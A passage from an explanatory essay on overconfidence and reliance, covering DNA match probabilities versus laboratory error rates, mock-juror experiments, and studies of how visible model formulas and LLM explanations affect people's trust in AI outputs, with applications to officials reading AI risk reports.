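The students who had read for five minutes were the most overconfident and the least likely to ask for more symptoms. In the first experiment, Hong and colleagues estimated that they were 16 points more overconfident than the students who had read nothing. They were 9 points less accurate than each of the other groups, so only about 7 points of that gap came from higher confidence. In the second experiment, the three groups did not differ significantly in accuracy, so the overconfidence must have come mostly from higher confidence.

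This gives limited support to the idea that a little accurate information can lower accuracy, because it comes from only one of two experiments, and the same people took part in both. Hong and colleagues also publicly registered their hypotheses only after collecting the data. They did not really reproduce Oskamp's result either, since the tendency for overconfidence to rise as students saw more symptoms was not statistically significant.

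Hong and colleagues argue that the main danger of brief knowledge is that people stop looking for information too early. Their data clearly show students stopping early, but accuracy did not improve significantly across the stages, so students who declined to see more symptoms lost little. Stopping early would do more harm when the next piece of information is useful. For example, an official who reads the two-page summary of a system card, feels informed and doesn't ask the developer for the results of a missing test could make a much worse judgment.

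Fischhoff and Slovic (1978), in *A Little Learning*, reached a similar conclusion from eight experiments, one of them on horse racing. People who were slightly familiar with a task formed hypotheses about how to do it, failed to test them and became overconfident. Fischhoff and Slovic found no generally effective remedy.

In *The role of actively open minded thinking* (2013), by contrast, people who chose to gather more information before making an estimate did better when the information was predictive. Because they chose how much to gather, part of their advantage may come from being more careful in general. But the result fits the other experiments reasonably well, since in most cases where extra information failed to help, it had little to add or people could not combine it.

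### Feedback, expertise and incentives

Most of these experiments lasted an hour or less, and people who make predictions for a living, with something at stake, might learn to do better.

Rewards did not eliminate the problem. Knowing the team names reduced fans' earnings in Hall and colleagues' study, and the students in Oehler and colleagues' study could win prizes. In *Hope Over Experience*, National Football League (NFL) fans made predictions every week of the 2008 season, with rewards for accuracy and plenty of feedback, but were still too optimistic about their preferred teams at the end.

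Losing money isn't always a sign of bad judgment, though. In the early 1990s the newspaper *Daily Racing Form* began to print the Beyer Speed Figure, a number that summarises how well a horse ran in a past race. According to the Foster School of Business' *Betting on Knowledge*, which describes research by Darren Bernard, people then bet more and lost more. Racetrack bettors compete for a shared pool of money after the track has taken its cut. If everyone gets the same useful number, the odds adjust to it and nobody gains an advantage, but anyone who bets more pays more to the track. Those bettors could therefore have lost more money even if they had become better at judging horses.

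Feedback doesn't always correct overconfidence. In *Unskilled and optimistic*, competitive bridge players predicted their results before each session and learned the outcome afterwards. They stayed overconfident, even though they knew how good they were compared with other players and remembered their past results without bias. Weather forecasters are the best-known exception. The forecasts Brier tabulated in 1950 were badly overconfident, but Allan Murphy and Robert Winkler found in 1977 that forecasters' probabilities closely matched the actual frequencies. Forecasters predict the same kind of event every day and learn the outcome almost immediately. Bridge players also get quick feedback, so speed can't be the whole explanation. People may also find it easier to judge the weather honestly than to judge their own ability.

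Expertise improves calibration somewhat. *Diagnostic accuracy and metacognition in dermatology* tested people ranging from medical students to board-certified dermatologists and found overconfidence at every stage of training, but the students were the worst calibrated. On ten cases of melanoma, a dangerous skin cancer, the whole group was right 62.8% of the time and 69.2% confident. Slovic's handicappers, also experts, were almost perfectly calibrated with five variables and became overconfident only when they had more data than they had first asked for.

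An official who reads AI risk reports has some of this expertise but gets very little of the feedback. If the official concludes that a model is safe and nothing bad happens, that is only weak evidence of good judgment, because usually nothing bad would have happened anyway. Some smaller predictions can be checked within months, such as whether outside testers will get past a safeguard the developer calls strong, or whether the developer will change its rating. An official who wrote down in June the probability that Anthropic would raise its "very low" rating by the end of the summer could have scored that prediction in August.

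## Weighing a DNA match against the laboratory's error rate

Most of the extra statistics that Slovic's handicappers asked for added little to what they already had, but a forensic laboratory's error rate can matter far more than the headline figure it qualifies. When an expert tells a jury that a defendant's DNA matches a bloodstain, the headline figure is usually the random match probability. This is the chance that an unrelated person picked at random would have the same DNA profile, or set of tested genetic markers. For one stain in O. J. Simpson's 1995 murder trial, that probability was between 1 in 57 billion and 1 in 150 billion.

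The random match probability accounts only for coincidental matches. The laboratory's false positive rate is the chance that it reports a match between two samples with different profiles because someone switched two tubes, contaminated one sample with another or misread the result.

### Why the larger number governs

Suppose a laboratory always reports a match when the suspect really is the source of the sample. If the suspect is not the source, the laboratory can still report a match in two ways. The suspect may happen to share the true source's profile, which has probability m. Otherwise the profiles differ, and the laboratory reports a match by mistake with probability e. The total chance of a false report is

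m + (1 − m)e

If the match probability is 1 in a billion and the false positive rate is 1 in 1,000, the chance of a reported match for someone who is not the source is their sum, 0.001000001, or about 1 in 1,000. The likelihood ratio of the reported match is therefore about 1,000, not a billion. Testing more markers until the match probability was 1 in a trillion would still leave the sum at about 1 in 1,000, because nearly all of it comes from the false positive rate.

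Suppose the odds that the suspect is the source were 1 to 1,000 before the test, perhaps because police found the suspect by searching a database and have little other evidence. Multiplying these odds by 1,000 makes them about even. Someone who used only the match probability would multiply them by a billion and get a million to one.

Counting people gives the same answer. If one of 1,001 people left the stain and the laboratory tests them all, it reports a match for the true source and, on average, for one of the other 1,000 by mistake. Half of the reported matches are wrong, even though the chance that any of the other 1,000 people shares the profile by coincidence is only about one in a million.

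This table shows the odds that the suspect is the source after a reported match, when the match probability is 1 in a billion:

| False positive rate | Starting from 1 to 1,000 | Starting from 1 to 10 | Starting from 2 to 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zero | 1,000,000 to 1 | 100,000,000 to 1 | 2,000,000,000 to 1 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 10 to 1 | 1,000 to 1 | 20,000 to 1 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 1 to 1 | 100 to 1 | 2,000 to 1 |
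| 1 in 100 | 1 to 10 | 10 to 1 | 200 to 1 |

The share of reported DNA matches that are right depends on the other evidence as well as the laboratory's error rate, so a false positive rate of 1 in 1,000 does not mean that 999 of every 1,000 reported matches are right. Similarly, how far a clean result on an AI safety test can be trusted depends on how common dangerous models are. If a witness's evidence already makes the suspect a likely source of the DNA, an error rate of 1 in 1,000 matters little. It matters most when the DNA is nearly the whole case, as it was for Farah Jama. *Dealing with DNA Evidence in the Courtroom* reports that an Australian court convicted Jama, who was 19, of raping a woman in a venue he had never visited, and that the only evidence was DNA that turned out to be contaminated.

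### What mock jurors did with the numbers

In 1995 Jonathan Koehler, Audrey Chia and Samuel Lindsey tested whether jurors make this adjustment. Mock jurors gave verdicts in an invented case where the match probability was 1 in a billion and the laboratory's error rate was either 2 in 100 or 1 in 1,000. According to a review of earlier experiments in *Statistics in the Jury Box* (Kaye, Hans and colleagues, 2007), those who received only the match probability convicted twice as often as those who received the laboratory's error rate or a single combined rate.

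This is good evidence that a match probability on its own misleads people, since jurors who already allowed for error would not have changed their verdicts so much. It is weaker evidence for the combined figure, because the comparison pools jurors who received the error rate with jurors who received the combined figure. It also doesn't show that jurors were right to convict half as often. With an error rate of 1 in 1,000, a juror who started at even odds that the defendant was the source would still have reason to put the odds at 1,000 to 1 after the match.

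The rate of 2 in 100 is pessimistic but has a precedent. In the early days of DNA testing, a commercial laboratory reported one false match in 50 samples in each of its first two blind tests, according to *Laboratory Error Rates*, a text on a Dartmouth College website. Koehler and his colleagues analysed tests that dozens of laboratories took between 1988 and 1994, and found lower false match rates, from one in several hundred to one in several thousand.

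Koehler (1996), in *On Conveying the Probative Value of DNA Evidence*, then tested how the wording of the statistic affects jurors. He gave 256 people eligible for jury service a written summary of a rape case. The victim was "pretty sure" that the defendant was her attacker, and his DNA matched the semen sample. Participants read one of three statements about the match, with the number set at either 100 or 1,000:

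| What the expert told them | Average probability that the defendant was the source | Voted guilty |
|---|---|---|
| About 1 person in 100 (or 1,000) has this profile | 65% | 21% |
| The match is 100 (or 1,000) times more likely if he is the source than if he is not | 75% | 35% |
| Given the match, he is 100 (or 1,000) times more likely to be the source than not | 80% | 41% |

The statements in the top two rows describe the same evidence, since the likelihood ratio is one divided by the frequency. The claim in the bottom row is stronger and depends on the other evidence, so no DNA test can support it alone. Participants treated the likelihood ratio more like this stronger claim than like the frequency, although the difference in guilty votes between the top two rows narrowly missed statistical significance.

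Koehler's experiment did not test a combined figure, because the expert gave participants no error rate and said only that there is always room for error and coincidental matches. But anyone who gives jurors a combined figure has to put it into words, and in this experiment changing the wording nearly doubled the guilty votes, while a tenfold change in the number had no detectable effect.

Even participants who had in effect been told by the expert that the defendant was at least 99% likely to be the source gave an average estimate of only 80%. Koehler suggested that jurors may average the DNA evidence with the victim's uncertain identification instead of adding the two together. This would be the same kind of dilution that the drug experiments found, though he noted that his study did not test this explanation.

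### Jurors who give a match too little weight

Most experiments have found that mock jurors give evidence too little weight. In their review, Kaye and colleagues conclude that jurors fairly consistently move their estimates less than Bayes' rule requires. This makes it harder to decide whether to replace the match probability with a larger number that also includes the laboratory's error rate, which would be an easy decision if jurors generally took the match probability at face value.

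Their own experiment was much more realistic than most. They showed a 70-minute video of a robbery trial to 480 people who had reported for jury duty in Delaware, who then deliberated in juries of eight. The evidence was mitochondrial DNA from hairs in the robber's sweatshirt. This type of DNA identifies people less precisely, because everyone in the same maternal line shares it. The prosecution's expert said the test would exclude 99.98% of white men, leaving about six possible sources in the area. The defence's expert said there were about 57.

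Most jurors accepted the defence's criticism of the calculation. Many also seemed to agree with the defence lawyer that the match was worthless because dozens of other men might match too. This is a mistake, since a match that narrows thousands of men down to 57 is strong evidence, even if it isn't enough to convict. Errors favouring the defence were more common than errors favouring the prosecution, but the comparison was not quite fair, because the researchers had the defence lawyer argue for the defence's error and kept the prosecution from suggesting its own.

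*Juror Understanding of DNA Evidence* (Nance and Morris, 2005), a large study of people in an Illinois jury pool, is the hardest result to reconcile with the expectation that an error rate makes jurors more cautious. Adding a relatively large laboratory error rate either had no discernible effect or made jurors more willing to convict. The study also found that jurors undervalued match evidence. The match probability was 1 in 40,000, and the false positive rate, which only some groups received, was 1 in 1,000. For a juror who had assumed the laboratory made no errors, the false positive rate should have cut the likelihood ratio from 40,000 to about 980.

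But few jurors assume that laboratories never make errors. A juror who had guessed an error rate of 1 in 100 would have good reason to trust the match more after learning that the rate is 1 in 1,000. So some of the jurors who became more willing to convict may have been reasoning well. This could also explain part of the difference from the 1995 experiment, where one of the error rates was 2 in 100, although the other was also 1 in 1,000.

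Related slides by Nance, Ferguson and colleagues, *Presenting Forensic Data*, describe an experiment in which a random match was much more likely (1 in 25) than a laboratory error (1 in 1,000), so the error rate barely mattered. The participants were potential jurors at another Illinois court. Without any DNA evidence, they put the probability of guilt at 36% on average. The average was 60% when an expert simply reported a match, and 48% when the expert also gave both probabilities. The researchers calculated that the match should have raised it to 88%, though the inputs on their slide give 91%. In this experiment, adding the accurate probabilities left people further from the right answer than reporting only the match.

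Some of this apparent undervaluing may come from how researchers calculated the right answer. If they considered only the chance of a coincidental match, they would expect a match probability of 1 in a million to multiply a juror's odds by a million. But a juror who assumes that the laboratory errs once in 1,000 cases should multiply them by only about 1,000, and would look far too cautious by the researchers' standard.

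Thompson and Newman (2015), in *Lay Understanding of Forensic Statistics*, built a Bayesian model that accounts for laboratory error. They asked 541 Americans online to judge a sexual assault case before and after learning that either DNA or a shoeprint from the victim's bathroom matched the defendant. The match was either moderately strong (1 in 100) or very strong (1 in a million). In cross-examination, the expert conceded that the statistic covered only coincidence, not laboratory error or planted evidence. Participants also estimated how likely each of the three was to incriminate an innocent man. From these estimates, the model calculated how far the match should have moved them.

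The weight people gave the DNA evidence fitted the model. Among those who marked the chance of guilt on a scale where each step multiplied the odds by about ten, DNA evidence moved the average answer up by about 2.1 steps. Anyone who had taken 1 in a million at face value would have moved up six steps. Shoeprint evidence moved people by only 0.9 steps, too little even under the model.

The model tests whether people's judgments are consistent with each other, not whether they are accurate. Participants who greatly overestimated how often police plant evidence would still fit the model if they discounted the match accordingly. The result shows that ordinary people can recognize that the strength of a DNA match depends on more than a tiny match probability, at least after a lawyer has pointed this out.

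*Do Jurors Give Appropriate Weight to Forensic Identification Evidence?* (Thompson, Kaasa and Peterson, 2013) reports two earlier experiments with undergraduates and people from a county jury pool. Participants' judgments broadly followed Bayes' rule, and both their verdicts and their estimates of guilt responded to the chance of a false report. However, they gave the DNA too much weight when that chance was high relative to the match probability, as it is in the worked example. A combined figure should help most in such cases.

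Jurors' existing beliefs about a technique also seem to affect the result. In a later study summarised by CSAFE, a US research centre for forensic statistics, stating an error rate led mock jurors to give the evidence less weight only when it was a fingerprint identification.

### One figure or two

Koehler wanted experts to include the laboratory's error rate in the likelihood ratio. He mainly argued that jurors receive a laboratory's report of a match, not the match itself. Courts don't treat an eyewitness's statement as certain proof of what happened, and he thought they should treat a laboratory's report the same way.

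A combined figure would also spare jurors a calculation that is easy to get wrong. Someone who sees a match probability of 1 in a billion next to an error rate of 1 in 1,000 might multiply them and conclude that the evidence is even stronger than the match probability suggests. Someone who averages the powers of ten gets 1 in a million, which is still a thousand times too strong. The correct answer is about 1 in 1,000, so jurors can almost ignore the match probability, which probably feels wrong after an expert has spent an hour explaining it.

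Instructing jurors may not correct this error. Kaye and colleagues list a 1999 experiment in which researchers told mock jurors that the chance of a coincidental match was 1 in a billion and the chance of a laboratory error was 2 in 100, and tried explaining how to combine the two. The jurors still gave the match too little weight.

Several scientists nevertheless opposed a single figure. *Laboratory Error Rates* holds that coincidence and laboratory error are different phenomena and "cannot and should not be combined", though jurors should consider both. Why Evolution Is True's *Errors in forensic DNA testing are still pervasive* (2018), a blog post by a geneticist who used to testify about DNA statistics, reports that prosecutors made a similar argument and called the two calculations "apples and oranges". This objection is mathematically wrong. The causes differ, but either can put an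 innocent person's name on a match report, so their probabilities add up.

The better objection is that nobody knows the error rate in a particular case. For this reason, the US National Research Council concluded in 1996 that combining error rates with match probabilities was "inappropriate". Its chapter on laboratories, *Ensuring High Standards of Laboratory Performance*, accepts that the risk of error can never be zero. But it notes that proficiency tests, in which analysts compare samples whose sources the organisers already know, are meant to find and correct problems, not to measure error rates. The council's preferred safeguard was to keep part of each sample so that another laboratory could retest it.

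Koehler replied that an average is still the best starting point when nobody knows the details. About half of marriages end in divorce, and newlyweds who think the figure doesn't apply to them because they love each other are probably too optimistic. Similarly, not every laboratory can be better than average, though each can give reasons to think it is.

This reply is convincing as an argument against using zero, but less convincing as an argument for any specific number. Koehler himself calculated that a laboratory with ten correct answers out of ten could still have an error rate as high as 26%, and that 100 out of 100 would lower the upper limit only to 3%. By the same method, showing that the rate is below 1 in 1,000 would take about 3,000 correct answers in a row. A typical open test, in which analysts know they are being tested, had about five samples, and the guidelines of the time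 required each analyst to take at least two tests a year. At that pace, a laboratory with ten analysts would need about thirty years.

Judges faced the same problem and did not always handle it well. When Koehler testified in a Virginia case in 1995, the judge refused to let him discuss errors in proficiency tests because there was no evidence that Virginia's own laboratory had made any. In the Simpson trial, the prosecution's statistician, Bruce Weir, rejected "the notion of error rates in case work". His likelihood ratios left out laboratory error, and the prosecution replaced them with frequencies after the defence objected.

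A combined figure also does not show how much a second test would help. Suppose two suspects each start at odds of 1 to 1,000 and the laboratory's false positive rate is 1 in 1,000. One suspect's profile has a match probability of 1 in a billion and the other's has a match probability of 1 in 1,000. After one reported match, the combined figures are about 1 in 1,000 and 1 in 500, so the two cases look much alike. If a second laboratory with the same error rate independently reports a match, the odds for the suspect with the rare profile rise to about 1,000 to 1. The odds for the other suspect rise only to about even, because retesting cannot rule out a coincidental match.

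That calculation assumes that the two laboratories' errors are independent, but a sample contaminated before it reached either laboratory would produce the same error in both. Thompson, who was on Simpson's defence team, argues in *DNA Evidence in the O.J. Simpson Trial* (1996) that this was the real weakness in the Simpson case. He accepts that duplicate testing greatly reduced the concern about errors in the DNA laboratories. But a police technician had spilled some of Simpson's blood while working with a reference sample, and soon afterwards handled evidence from the crime scene. The prosecution replied that control samples from the scene had stayed clean. A single error rate averaged over many laboratories would not have helped the jury settle that dispute.

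If an expert can give only one number, the combined figure is better than the match probability, because it is roughly right when the DNA is nearly all the evidence, whereas the match probability can be wrong by a factor of a million. A more promising approach is to state both the match probability and the error rate, then add them for the jury by counting people, as in the example of the 1,001 suspects. Kaye and colleagues report that when Lindsey and other researchers tried something similar in 2003, people who were given the expected numbers of true and false positives made more accurate estimates. An expert who is unsure of the error rate can do the count at both 1 in 100 and 1 in 10,000, so the jury can see whether the uncertainty would change the verdict.

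## Pricing apartments with a model whose workings are visible

A laboratory's error rate shows how often it is wrong, but not whether it is wrong in the case at hand. A juror who could follow the analysts' work step by step might be able to tell. Many people want AI systems to show their workings for the same reason. They hope this will reduce over-reliance, which is following an AI system's output when it is wrong. But in experiments, visible workings have sometimes made over-reliance worse, and they have helped mainly when people could check them quickly.

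*Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability* (Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Goldstein and colleagues, 2021) reports four preregistered experiments with 3,800 people recruited online. Participants estimated what apartments on New York's Upper West Side had sold for, with help from a statistical model. Everyone saw the same eight facts about each apartment, such as its floor area, number of bathrooms and distance from the subway. Some participants also saw the model's formula, while others had a black box that gave only a price. In both groups, half had a model that used all eight facts and half had one that used only floor area and number of bathrooms. The researchers built the two models to give the same rounded price for almost every apartment, so only the presentation differed.

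The formula with two facts was

price = $350,000 × bathrooms + $1,000 × square feet − $260,000

The formula works fairly well for ordinary apartments, but the researchers also included some odd ones. The oddest in the first experiment was an invented apartment with one bedroom, three bathrooms and 726 square feet. The formula prices it at $1,516,000, which participants saw rounded to $1.5 million. With one bathroom it would be $816,000, so the formula adds $700,000 for two more bathrooms, even though they leave less space for everything else.

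### Guessing, following and correcting the model

In the first experiment, 1,250 people priced ten ordinary apartments and then two odd ones. Those who had a model first guessed what price it would give, then saw its price and gave their own. The table shows average results for the ordinary apartments:

| Model | Error in guessing the model's price | Distance between own price and model's | Error against the real sale price |
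|---|---|---|---|
| Two facts, formula visible | $132,000 | $155,000 | $233,000 |
| Eight facts, formula visible | $261,000 | $164,000 | $248,000 |
| Two facts, black box | $206,000 | $144,000 | $232,000 |
| Eight facts, black box | $239,000 | $151,000 | $234,000 |
| No model | – | – | $331,000 |

People who saw the short formula were by far the best at guessing the model's price, so they had understood it. But they didn't follow the model more closely than people with the black-box model that used eight facts, and their own prices were no more accurate. Everyone who had a model did better than people without one, but they would have done better still by accepting its price every time, because its average error on these ten apartments was only about $180,000.

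The odd apartment with three bathrooms tested whether people could catch a large mistake. The researchers expected the visible formula to help, but people who saw it stayed closer to the model's inflated price than people with a black box did. The researchers then ran a second experiment with 750 new participants and cut all prices to a tenth, in case New York prices had confused people. The result was the same. Converted from the test statistics to the measure used for the drug experiments, the effect size d is about 0.19 in the first experiment and 0.34 in the second. These effects are about as large as the effect of adding minor side effects to a list of serious ones.

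The invented apartment has no sale price, so this result relies on the researchers' judgment that the model overpriced it. The other odd apartment was real, with one bedroom and two bathrooms. It sold for about $649,000, but the two-fact model priced it at $1.19 million. People without a model priced it most accurately, and those with a visible formula did worse than those with a black box (d ≈ 0.36 in the first experiment). However, the two groups with a model did not clearly differ in how far their prices were from the model's, so the evidence from this apartment is less consistent.

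For ordinary apartments, people who saw a formula gave estimates slightly further from the model's than other participants did, by about $12,000 on average in the first experiment. They therefore trusted the model a little less where it was more accurate than they were, and more where it was badly wrong. An official who reads a developer's full argument could make the same two mistakes, disputing sound ratings and accepting one that rests on a bad assumption.

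### Why the formula got in the way

In the third experiment, with 1,000 participants, the visible formula did no harm. The main change was that people priced all twelve apartments themselves before they saw the model, then revised their prices. Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues proposed two reasons this change might have helped.

One possible explanation was anchoring, the tendency to stay near a number already in view. In the earlier experiments, people gave their own price while looking at their guess of the model's price. Someone who knew the formula would correctly guess a very high price for the apartment with three bathrooms, and might then stay near it. People with a black box tended to assume, wrongly, that the model would adjust for the odd layout, so they guessed lower and had a lower anchor. In the third experiment, everyone's anchor was their own earlier price.

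The other reason was information overload, by which the researchers meant overload of visual attention, not of working memory. A formula takes up space on the screen and attracts attention, so people may not notice that a small apartment has three bathrooms.

A fourth experiment with 800 people removed the guessing step, and with it the guess that could have served as an anchor. Everyone had the two-fact model, and for the odd apartments half of the participants saw a message that pointed out the unusual layout. The researchers also added an even odder apartment, with three bathrooms in 350 square feet. Participants' average prices were:

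| Apartment | Model's price | Formula visible | Black box | Formula visible, with message | Black box, with message |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 726 square feet | $1.5M | $1.43M | $1.32M | $1.27M | $1.27M |
| 350 square feet | $1.1M | $1.03M | $0.92M | $0.89M | $0.84M |

Without the message, people who saw the formula again stayed closer to the model's mistake, with a d of about 0.35 for both apartments, so anchoring on a guess can't fully explain the effect. With the message, the difference between the formula and the black box was no longer statistically significant.

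This fits the overload explanation but doesn't prove it. The message would also have helped if people had noticed the three bathrooms but assumed the formula accounted for them. If a crowded screen was the problem, a formula with eight facts should have hidden the odd layout much better than one with two, but the number of facts made little difference to how well people corrected the model's large mistakes. The researchers did not track where people looked or what they were thinking, so they could not tell these explanations apart.

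More information did some harm on the ordinary apartments. People who saw the eight-fact formula were the worst at guessing the model's price, and their own prices were slightly less accurate than everyone else's. But the largest gap in accuracy between any two presentations was about $16,000, roughly 1% of the average sale price. The researchers also found this pattern only when they went back to the data after the fourth experiment.

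The visible formula was very useful to the researchers themselves, who saw that it gave too much credit for bathrooms and used this to design an apartment that it would misprice. They had time, expertise and a reason to look for a flaw, while participants had a few minutes and a flat fee of between $1 and $2.50. A regulator's technical staff are more like the researchers, and an official with ten minutes is more like the participants.

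Pricing the apartments first seems to be a good defence, but only if people do it before they learn how the model works. In a small trial run for the third experiment, participants priced each apartment before seeing the model's price for it, but they had already seen the model price earlier apartments. Those who had seen the two-fact formula gave prices closer to the model's than other participants did, probably because they had absorbed its way of valuing bathrooms. Likewise, an official who has read a developer's reasoning can no longer give a fully independent estimate.

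### Explanations from language models

The apartment experiments used a formula with a few numbers. Since then, most researchers in this area have turned to language models, which can write a fluent explanation for almost any answer.

Cohen, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making*, separated the effect of an AI's answer from the effect of its explanation. They gave 27 master's students visual puzzles that involved finding the missing panel in a grid of shapes. The students first answered alone, then saw the AI's answer, and finally saw an explanation, either written or a heatmap of the parts of the image that had most influenced the AI. They could change their answer each time. They got 37.0% right alone, 49.8% after seeing the AI's answer and 48.8% after seeing the explanation. Their average confidence at these three stages was 3.66,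 3.61 and 3.81 on a five-point scale.

The AI's answer improved the students' accuracy but didn't raise their confidence. The explanation then made them slightly more confident, with no gain in accuracy. When the AI was wrong, they were right 33.7% of the time both before and after the explanation. A sample of 27 students is too small to rule out a modest effect on accuracy, but these results resemble those for Slovic's handicappers, who grew more confident with more data but picked no more winners.

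A larger experiment tested whether the style of an explanation matters. Marusich, Dhooghe and colleagues (2026), in *Human Decision-Making with Persuasive and Narrative LLM Explanations*, asked 320 people to predict either whether a student would pass a course or whether a person's income was above a threshold. Everyone saw a table of facts about the person and a prediction from GPT-4o, an OpenAI model. Three groups also saw an explanation that the researchers had told GPT-4o to write in a neutral, persuasive or extremely persuasive style.

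None of the explanations made people more accurate than the prediction alone did. The neutral explanation made people follow the AI significantly more often, and the persuasive one probably did too. The extremely persuasive one slowed people down but did not clearly make them follow the AI more often, perhaps because they found it overdone. In an exploratory analysis, people's reliance on wrong predictions rose at least as much as their reliance on correct ones, which would explain why following a fairly accurate AI more often did not make them more accurate.

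In this experiment, GPT-4o was told to give its prediction first and then explain it, so it argued for the answer it had already given, whether or not that answer was right. If such explanations are equally convincing for right and wrong answers, their likelihood ratio is 1, and an ideal reader would ignore them. The participants also had little to check the explanations against, because the explanations drew on facts that were already in the table, and nobody can be sure from a student's study time and absences whether the student passed.

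People may also judge an explanation by whether they like its conclusion. *Critical or Compliant?* (2025) found that agreement with a model's answer was the strongest influence on people's trust in it, even when the visible reasoning contained errors. People were especially bad at noticing missing steps.

### Explanations that people can check

Explanations have reduced over-reliance in some experiments. The clearest example is *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making* (Vasconcelos, Jörke and colleagues, 2022), in which 731 people across five studies chose which of four exits a maze led to. A simulated AI suggested an exit and was right 80% of the time. Some people also saw the AI's route highlighted on the maze. When the AI was wrong, the route went through a wall, so anyone who followed it could find the mistake.

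The highlighted route made no clear difference in mazes of 10 by 10 or 25 by 25 squares, but in mazes of 50 by 50 squares it reduced over-reliance and improved accuracy. Vasconcelos and colleagues argue that people weigh the effort of checking against the effort of other options. In a small maze, finding the exit is almost as easy as checking the route. In a large maze, finding the exit alone takes much longer than checking a route.

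Giving the same information as a list of directions ("left, up, right") did not help. People over-relied on the AI as much as they did with no explanation. They would have had to trace each step on the maze to find the wall. When the researchers instead turned the route blue after it crossed a wall, over-reliance fell to zero. Only 15 people saw the blue version, and each saw about three wrong suggestions, so the true rate could still be several percent or more. But people seem unlikely to accept a route after noticing that it goes through a wall.

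Over-reliance was also lower when each correct maze earned 50 cents rather than one cent. Officials usually have more at stake, which should encourage checking, but they still have only ten minutes before the meeting.

A maze solution is unusually easy to check, because any route that reaches the exit without crossing a wall is correct. Logic questions come closer to what a regulator reads. In another experiment, Cohen and colleagues gave 80 students ten questions based on the US law school admission test, along with ChatGPT-5's answers. They chose the questions so that six of the answers were right and four were wrong. Students who saw only the answers got 48.5% of the questions right, while those who also saw the AI's explanations got 72.5% right. The students who saw explanations corrected more of the AI's mistakes (47.5% against 27.5%) and accepted more of its correct answers (89.2% against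 62.5%). They were the only group to do better than the AI's 60%.

Explanations may have helped here and not in the visual puzzles because a logical argument is already in words. A reader can check each claim against the text of the question, but has to translate a written explanation of a visual pattern back into shapes. But the two tasks also used different models, so the explanations may have been better in the logic task. Each group had only 20 students, and even those with explanations missed more than half of the AI's mistakes. Explanations written by human experts produced much smaller gains, with 55.5% of answers right.

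Answers to factual questions are harder to check by reasoning alone, since a false claim can sound as plausible as a true one. In *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models*, Kim, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues (2025) gave 308 people difficult questions with answers from an invented AI system. Explanations made people more likely to accept both correct and incorrect answers. Clickable sources made them less likely to accept incorrect answers. Sources also made them more likely to accept correct ones, though less so than explanations did. Both explanations and sources made people more confident and less likely to ask a follow-up question.

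Kim and colleagues also found that people relied less on wrong answers when the explanation contradicted itself, even compared with when there was no explanation. Only 3 of the 12 explanations for wrong answers contained a contradiction, and the researchers had not assigned these at random, so something else about those three questions could have made people more suspicious. But it makes sense that a contradiction would help, because readers can notice one without knowing anything about the subject.

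People's preferences are a poor guide to which explanations help them find mistakes. In *Do Reasoning Representations Help Humans Evaluate LLM Outputs?* (Lim, Shin and Hong, 2026), 50 people examined GPT-5's reasoning on arithmetic, factual and logic problems in six formats, with a single error planted in some of the solutions. People preferred formats that began with a plan or divided the problem into parts, but were better at finding the errors in plain step-by-step reasoning. With the preferred formats, they also raised more false alarms about correct solutions and reported high trust but little willingness to check.

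A checkable format can also fail if it is too long. Several people interviewed for *When the Chain Breaks* (2026) said long reasoning traces were repetitive and hard to follow, and suggested shorter ones that highlight assumptions and turning points.

### Separating checks from reassurance

An added detail can help a reader catch an error only if it would look different when the answer is wrong. For example, a proposed route might run through a wall, or a cited source might not support the claim. A fluent argument for whatever answer the model gave mostly looks the same either way, so it can reassure readers without helping them. The reader must also be able to notice the difference with less effort than redoing the work would take. The apartment formula did contain evidence of its own flaw, but few participants found it until someone drew their attention to the bathrooms.

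Much of the text in a risk report could be the same whether or not the rating was right. If a developer writes that its experts considered several threats and judged each unlikely, an official learns very little, because experts who had missed something could write the same sentence. The number of test runs, the number of failures and a few of the failed attempts in full are more useful, because they can contradict the rating. But the official still has to find the contradiction, and the apartment experiments suggest that a busy reader may miss it.

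Omissions are the hardest errors to catch by reading a report. A test the developer never ran leaves nothing on the page to check, and readers who rarely notice a missing step in a short argument are unlikely to notice a missing test in 319 pages. An official could guard against this by listing the tests they expect before opening the report, much as participants did better when they priced the apartments themselves first. An outside auditor could also point out which part of the report is unusual, as the warning message did for the apartments.

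## Reading X-rays and loan files with an AI risk score

Few participants in the apartment and puzzle experiments knew the task well. Radiologists and loan officers know theirs well, and they see an AI's score alongside a file they could judge without it. But experiments haven't shown that they are better than untrained people at deciding when to trust the score and when to overrule it. Their expertise also creates a problem, because the AI's score is often based on the same evidence they have studied.

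### Radiologists and an AI's probabilities

For *Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence*, Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues (2026) recruited 227 professional radiologists, most of them through companies that read scans remotely for American hospitals. The radiologists looked at chest X-rays of past patients and estimated the probability that each patient had certain abnormalities. The researchers varied whether the radiologists also saw the patient's history (the referring doctor's notes, vital signs and laboratory results) and whether they saw an AI's probabilities. The AI had learned from about 224,000 X-rays and used only the image.

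Definitive tests don't exist for most of these conditions, so the researchers measured accuracy as agreement with the average opinion of five experienced chest specialists, who saw both the X-ray and the patient's history. By that standard, the AI was more accurate than 78% of the radiologists. Seeing its probabilities brought the radiologists' estimates about 18% closer to the AI's but made them no more accurate on average. Seeing the patient's history reduced the average distance between the radiologists' estimates and the specialists' average opinion by 4%. Some of that gain may come from the choice of standard, since the specialists had read the same history, but the history also contained information that the AI lacked.

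Gains and losses in accuracy cancelled out in the average. Radiologists became more accurate when the AI was almost certain that an abnormality was absent, and less accurate when it gave an intermediate probability. The AI's probabilities also helped radiologists who had been unsure and harmed those who had been confident that nothing was wrong. Cash bonuses for accuracy made no significant difference.

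By Good's argument, an ideal reasoner would not expect to lose accuracy by seeing the AI's probability, so the radiologists must have combined it badly with what they already knew. To find out how, Agarwal and colleagues fitted a formula to cases that the same radiologist had read both with and without the AI:

log odds with the AI = b × (log likelihood ratio of the AI's evidence) + d × (log odds without the AI)

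An ideal reasoner has b and d both equal to 1. The estimates were 0.26 for b and 0.88 for d, so radiologists gave the AI roughly a quarter of the weight it deserved. This alone would not have harmed them, because moving too little in the right direction is still better than not moving at all. The formula fitted the data much better when the researchers also assumed that radiologists mistakenly treated the AI's probability as independent of their own reading, although both came from the same X-ray. The researchers had not preregistered this part of the analysis, but it reproduced the harm from middling scores, which underweighting could not.

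### Counting the same evidence twice

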